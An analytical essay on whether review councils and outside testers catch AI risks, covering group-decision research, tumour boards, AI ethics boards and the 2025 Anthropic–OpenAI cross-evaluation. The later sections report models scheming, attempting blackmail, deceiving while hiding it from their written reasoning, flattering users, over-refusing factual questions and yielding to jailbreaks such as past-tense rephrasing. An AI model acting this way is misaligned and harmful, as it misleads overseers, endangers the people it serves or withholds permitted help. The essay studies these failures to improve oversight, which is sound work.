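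Discussion favours facts that everyone already knows because more people can mention them. If each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one member has a 40% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³). On average, the group would hear about 2.4 of the three reasons to launch and 2.4 of the six reasons to delay, so the arguments would seem evenly balanced. Since all three members favoured launching beforehand, they would probably still do so.

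In Stasser and Titus's first experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. When every student had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers distributed the information among the students to form a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the information. They discussed shared facts far more than unshared ones, and meeting in person rather than communicating by computer made no clear difference. Groups made better decisions when they discussed more of the unshared facts. *Quality of group decisions by board members* cites the meta-analysis to explain why boards with varied expertise may not make better decisions,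 and adds that groups tend to stick with the option most members preferred before the discussion.

These experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect, because the researchers arranged the facts so that each member's information was misleading. In a real council, a specialist's knowledge will often support what the others already think. But a danger that only one discipline recognises is the kind of fact that forms a hidden profile.

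Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2006 that groups of three found the hidden best candidate more often when members disagreed at the start, even if none of them favoured that candidate. Disagreement made the discussion more thorough. In earlier experiments by Stasser and colleagues, groups mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew when everyone was told each member's area of expertise. Telling only the experts was not enough. Appointing a devil's advocate can also improve decisions, but it causes more personal conflict and may help less when the best choice is very well hidden.

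Writing down verdicts before the discussion preserves early disagreement, but in the example it would have recorded three votes to launch. Members should also write down the facts and concerns behind their verdicts, and the chair should go through every list before anyone argues for a decision. The group would then see all six reasons to delay.

### What hospital case conferences change

Hospitals have the longest record of mixed panels whose decisions researchers can check against outcomes. At a tumour board, surgeons, cancer physicians, radiologists, pathologists and others discuss how to treat individual patients. A 2011 review by Benjamin Lamb and colleagues found that these meetings changed the individual physician's plan in 2% to 52% of cases, depending on the study. Hospitals could not carry out the board's decision in 1% to 16% of cases. In a 2016 review by Brindha Pillay and colleagues,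 4% to 45% of the patients discussed had changes to their diagnostic reports.

These wide ranges partly reflect which patients the boards discussed, since a board that sees only difficult cases has more to change. A changed plan is also not necessarily better. Pillay and colleagues found that patients whose cases were discussed at a meeting had more accurate and complete assessments of how far their cancer had spread, but found little evidence that they lived longer.

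In the most encouraging outcome study, Eileen Kesson and colleagues (2012) followed 13,722 women with breast cancer in and around Glasgow, where hospitals introduced multidisciplinary teams in 1995. Before the change, deaths from breast cancer were 11% higher there than in neighbouring areas without such teams, and afterwards they were 18% lower. The comparison rules out improvements that happened everywhere as the cause, but not other changes Glasgow made at the same time, such as greater specialisation among surgeons.

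Nancy Keating and colleagues (2013) found much less benefit from tumour boards in a study of 138 hospitals for US military veterans. They compared hospitals with and without boards on 27 measures of care for several cancers. Only seven measures differed significantly, some of them in favour of hospitals without boards, and only one difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But they knew only whether a hospital had a board, not which patients it discussed or how well it worked.

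How the meetings work may explain some of the difference. Lamb and colleagues found that physicians made the decisions, nurses rarely had an active role, and the teams seldom discussed what patients wanted. A nurse may be the only person at the meeting who knows that a patient can't travel for daily radiotherapy. If the nurse doesn't speak, the team can choose a treatment that suits the tumour but that the patient won't complete.

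None of these studies tested demographic diversity, so they are not evidence for or against it. In research on workplace teams, neither demographic differences nor differences in job or function have an average correlation above 0.1 with team performance. These averages cover many tasks that need no special knowledge, so they are weak evidence about whether a particular council lacks a discipline it needs.

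## Review councils and outside testers at AI companies

AI companies have set up review councils, but nearly all of these can only give advice, so a council that notices a danger may still not prevent it. Hospitals, by contrast, carry out most of what their tumour boards decide. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares several of the AI companies' councils and examines which features help to reduce risk. The table also includes a council that OpenAI created later.

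| Council | Members | Power | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AETHER committee | 20 | Advises the company's leaders | Questions about new AI technology |
| Google's external council (2019) | 8 | Advice only | Nothing, because Google closed it after a week |
| Axon's policing ethics board (2019–2022) | 11 | Advice only | Police technology, at two official meetings a year |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | Can overrule Meta on individual posts | Posts that are already online |
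| OpenAI's well-being council (since 2025) | 8 at first | Advice only | Plans for ChatGPT and the video app Sora |

Microsoft's AETHER (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) is an internal committee. Engineers regularly join its working groups, so it can hear about products early. DeepMind had a similar body, which Schuett and colleagues credit with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins.

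Google's council was supposed to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Employees petitioned to remove two controversial members, and a third member resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. A company may want a wide range of opinion on its council, but the council can collapse if employees find some members unacceptable.

### Expertise, independence and the power to block

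Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also argue that members of different genders, ethnic groups and regions make a board more likely to notice unprecedented risks, but they offer no measurements. Larger boards can include more kinds of people but find it harder to agree.

Employees on an internal review board know how the company works and can ask colleagues for information, but managers can dissolve the board, and members who object may suffer for it. Outside experts are freer to object, but they depend on information from the company, which can delay it or bury it in long documents.

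Meta tried to protect the Oversight Board by funding it several years in advance through a trust, though Meta appoints the trustees. The trust pays for a separate company, which has contracts with the members. Members work part-time for up to three terms of three years, and the bylaws require members from different parts of the world.

The Oversight Board was also the only board Schuett and colleagues found whose decisions bind the company. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, for example, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees. Its binding power covers single posts, after people have had time to see them. On general policy, the board can only make recommendations. Bell (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that the board asked Meta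 to prioritize user-reported AI content. In October, the board published its co-chairs' statement on Meta's conduct around elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

A council prevents harm only if the company shows it the product, a member notices the danger, and the company acts on the warning. Suppose a council sees half of a company's risky launches, notices the danger in 80% of those, and persuades the company half the time. It would prevent 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20% of the harms. If members from another discipline raised detection to 100%, the council would prevent 25%. If it instead saw every launch, or had the power to block the launches it found dangerous, it would prevent 40%. A more diverse membership mainly improves detection, which in this example is already the most reliable of the three steps.

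In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned. Axon later created a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a review council can make a company less careful, because other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the council to do it. AI agents on a team similarly left safety to one another until one of them had the job of checking the team's work as a whole.

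### The advisers who opposed ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a group that asks questions, gives advice and helps define healthy interactions with AI. The council has regular check-ins and meetings with OpenAI, which says it remains responsible for its own decisions. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* lists eight members, with expertise in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, but by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six.

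Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted some of its members on parental controls for ChatGPT, including which ones to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of those messages.

The council lacked a suicide prevention expert, an obvious gap noted in the headline of *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. But OpenAI also works with a network of clinicians who test ChatGPT's replies, including some who work in crisis intervention. They may have provided the missing expertise, as long as it reached the decision-makers.

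In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults who had verified their age. When the company briefed its wellbeing council in January 2026, the members unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get around the age check. OpenAI went ahead with the work anyway, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

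Two months later, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) names all three groups as sources of pressure. But heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, which relies on the Financial Times' anonymous sources, describes investor criticism and resistance inside the company as decisive. The council may have strengthened that resistance, or OpenAI may have dropped the feature for other reasons.

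The warning about minors was well founded. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, OpenAI's age check mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The company has about 100 million underage users a week, so the error could have let in 12 million of them. The feature never launched, so nobody knows whether the members were also right about emotional dependence. The case also doesn't show that a mixed council notices what others miss, because employees and investors raised concerns too.

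Expert advice about a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it works. Psychologists can improve the wording of an alert to parents, but someone also has to check that the system sends it. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens and promised that it would notify parents about dangerous chats. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, outside testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Other protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk and called on OpenAI to pause its marketing.

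### Specialists who try to make a model fail

Red-teamers are people a company asks to make its system fail. Unlike most councils, they usually see a model before the public does. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. They could make recommendations but could not stop the release.

GPT-4 is one of the clearest cases of specialists changing a model. OpenAI's technical report states that their findings led the company to collect more training data so that the model would refuse requests for help with making dangerous chemicals. A chemist is more likely than a software engineer to recognise that a set of instructions would work. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested the model on different tasks. CSIRO's *Diverse Team* reports that these included carrying out a phishing attack, hiding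 traces on a server and hiring people online for simple jobs.

Companies can also overrule testers. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's own expert testers said that a new version of GPT-4o felt slightly off. The company's measurements and trial users' reactions looked good, so it released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered people too much. OpenAI later said launching it was a mistake. The testers' warning was vague and did not identify flattery as the problem, which made it easy to outweigh with favorable measurements.

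Government testers have also gained early access to models. NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under which the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would receive major new models before and after their release. Early access gives the institute a chance to find problems before a model is released, but not the power to block the release.

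Other outsiders review a company's tests instead of its model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, recommended changes to OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR then published how the company followed up. It also reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Such reviews can find faults in a test that reviewers using it would miss, no matter how many there were.

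A company can also decide to hold back without a council or outside tester forcing it to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, while Altman said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. They wanted to understand problems that their own tests may have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off some safeguards outside the models and also tested their own models for comparison. All the models were already public, so the results could not affect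 their release.

OpenAI (2025) measured whether models put a developer's instructions above a user's, whether they resist tricks known as jailbreaks, how often they invent facts, and whether they scheme. For scheming, it ran each of 13 artificial situations 100 times. In one, an agent promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that the tool would produce a much better result.

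Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, AI agents based on Claude generated thousands of interactions with each model. An AI investigator also examined each model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns. Researchers wrote other scenarios by hand, in which a model could commit blackmail or leak documents.

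On some questions, the two companies' tests led to very different conclusions.

| Question | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Does o4-mini resist harmful requests? | Mostly, even when testers disguised the requests | Much less than o3 or Claude; it gave detailed help with simulated crimes |
| Which models refuse too much? | Claude, which declined up to 70% of factual questions | o3, in about 4% of extreme scenarios, against under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
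| Which models misbehave as agents? | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least | All of them attempted blackmail in some scenarios |

The o4-mini result is the best example of a problem that OpenAI's own tests did not reveal. OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, such as translating a question or asking how people did something in the past. o4-mini resisted most of these, but in Anthropic's simulations it helped with requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little persuasion. A model that refuses disguised requests in one test can therefore still comply with plain ones in a different setting.

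OpenAI's most striking result for Claude was its high refusal rate. Anthropic had also tested for refusals, but it counted inappropriate refusals in unusual scenarios, whereas OpenAI asked the models for facts, such as a person's date of birth, and did not let them search the web. Claude rarely invented an answer but often declined to give one. o3 gave more correct answers than Claude, and more wrong ones. On one of the two tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for both companies' leading models, so which behaviour is better depends partly on how much a user minds a wrong answer.

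OpenAI found that Claude was most vulnerable to harmful questions rephrased in the past tense. When Opus 4 deceived someone in the scheming tests, its written reasoning often avoided words associated with deception, while o3 usually stated openly that it planned to lie. Deception would therefore be harder to spot by reading Opus 4's reasoning than by reading o3's.

### Different priors or more tests

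These findings could mean that the two companies have different expectations about what can go wrong, or only that more tests find more problems. To tell which, OpenAI would have had to give its own staff the same amount of extra time and compare their findings with Anthropic's. Neither company made this comparison.

Some of the evidence suggests that the two companies had different priors about what was worth testing. OpenAI states that Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside OpenAI's usual range, including whistleblowing, spirituality and "bizarre behavior". OpenAI's staff could have written such tests but apparently hadn't thought them important enough. Anthropic's report, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, states that there are too many ways to design a scenario for one research team to explore them all.

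But OpenAI also writes that many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its own research agenda, and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses they revealed. This fits the simpler explanation. GPT-5, which OpenAI released before the results came out, improved on several of these weaknesses, and OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to its own new training method. There is no sign that Anthropic's findings changed that release.

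The exercise gives stronger evidence that the models themselves have different weaknesses. In one test, users tried to make a mathematics tutor reveal an answer. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or pity, such as a claim that the programme director had approved the request, but tended to give in when users claimed that the rules had changed, while o3 did the reverse. But knowing which company developed a model is only a rough guide to such differences. Research that Anthropic describes tested models from four developers on more than 300,000 conflicts between principles, and the models often responded very differently, even when they came from the same developer.

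Outside testers can also misjudge an unfamiliar model. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude models, its automatic grader often missed refusals that were not blunt. When a user posing as a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants, Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria that apply to every applicant, and the grader marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. After checking many of them by hand, OpenAI concluded that they explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 on that test.

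Anthropic's results may be biased towards Claude, because it used Claude to summarise and score conversations, and language models tend to favour models from their own family. Its software also didn't suit OpenAI's reasoning models well, which may have put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI developed most of its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the scenarios may miss weaknesses that only Claude has.

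Once a test exists, it doesn't matter much who runs it, so companies could get some of the benefit of an outsider's different assumptions by exchanging tests. Anthropic has released an auditing tool called Petri that anyone can use, but if every developer relied on the same tool, they would all miss the problems it misses. Researchers from different organisations can also design tests together. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes four further failures in models from across the industry, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

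### What official guidance asks for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends diverse teams and calls for people who did not build a system to help assess it regularly. These can be employees from elsewhere in the organisation or independent assessors. They should consult domain experts, users and affected communities as the organisation's risk tolerance requires. The framework does not give any of these people the right to stop a release.

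CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, advises project managers to build teams whose members differ in gender, race, age, sexual orientation and expertise. The disciplines it names include software engineering, social science and user experience. It also warns that people from different backgrounds may misunderstand one another and have more conflicts. It still considers software engineers the key members because they turn ethical decisions into code.

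CSIRO's summary claims that a diverse team can "effectively eliminate bias", which is much stronger than its evidence. Most of its examples are companies' efforts to recruit and include a wider range of staff, and these don't show whether the companies' systems became less biased. Neither CSIRO nor NIST tells organisations to measure what each discipline catches. A council can follow both sets of advice and still never hear facts that only one member knows.

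### No published catch rates

None of these companies seems to have published what share of serious problems its council or outside testers catch. This share is hard to measure because nobody knows how many real problems there are in total. In model testing, a company could estimate it by planting faults and counting how many the testers find, but this method is less suitable for a council that discusses a few products a year.

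Two groups that search for problems separately can estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose a developer finds 40 problems and an outside tester finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The developer found two thirds of the problems the tester found. If it also found two thirds of all problems, there are 40 ÷ ⅔ = 60 in total. Together the two groups found 50, so about ten remain. Biologists use this method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

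The estimate assumes that the two groups miss problems independently, so it is too low when they share blind spots. If another 40 problems lie where neither group looks, the estimate is still 60, although the true total is 100. Anthropic and OpenAI could not make even this rough estimate from what they published in 2025, because they reported scores and examples instead of listing the separate problems each had found.
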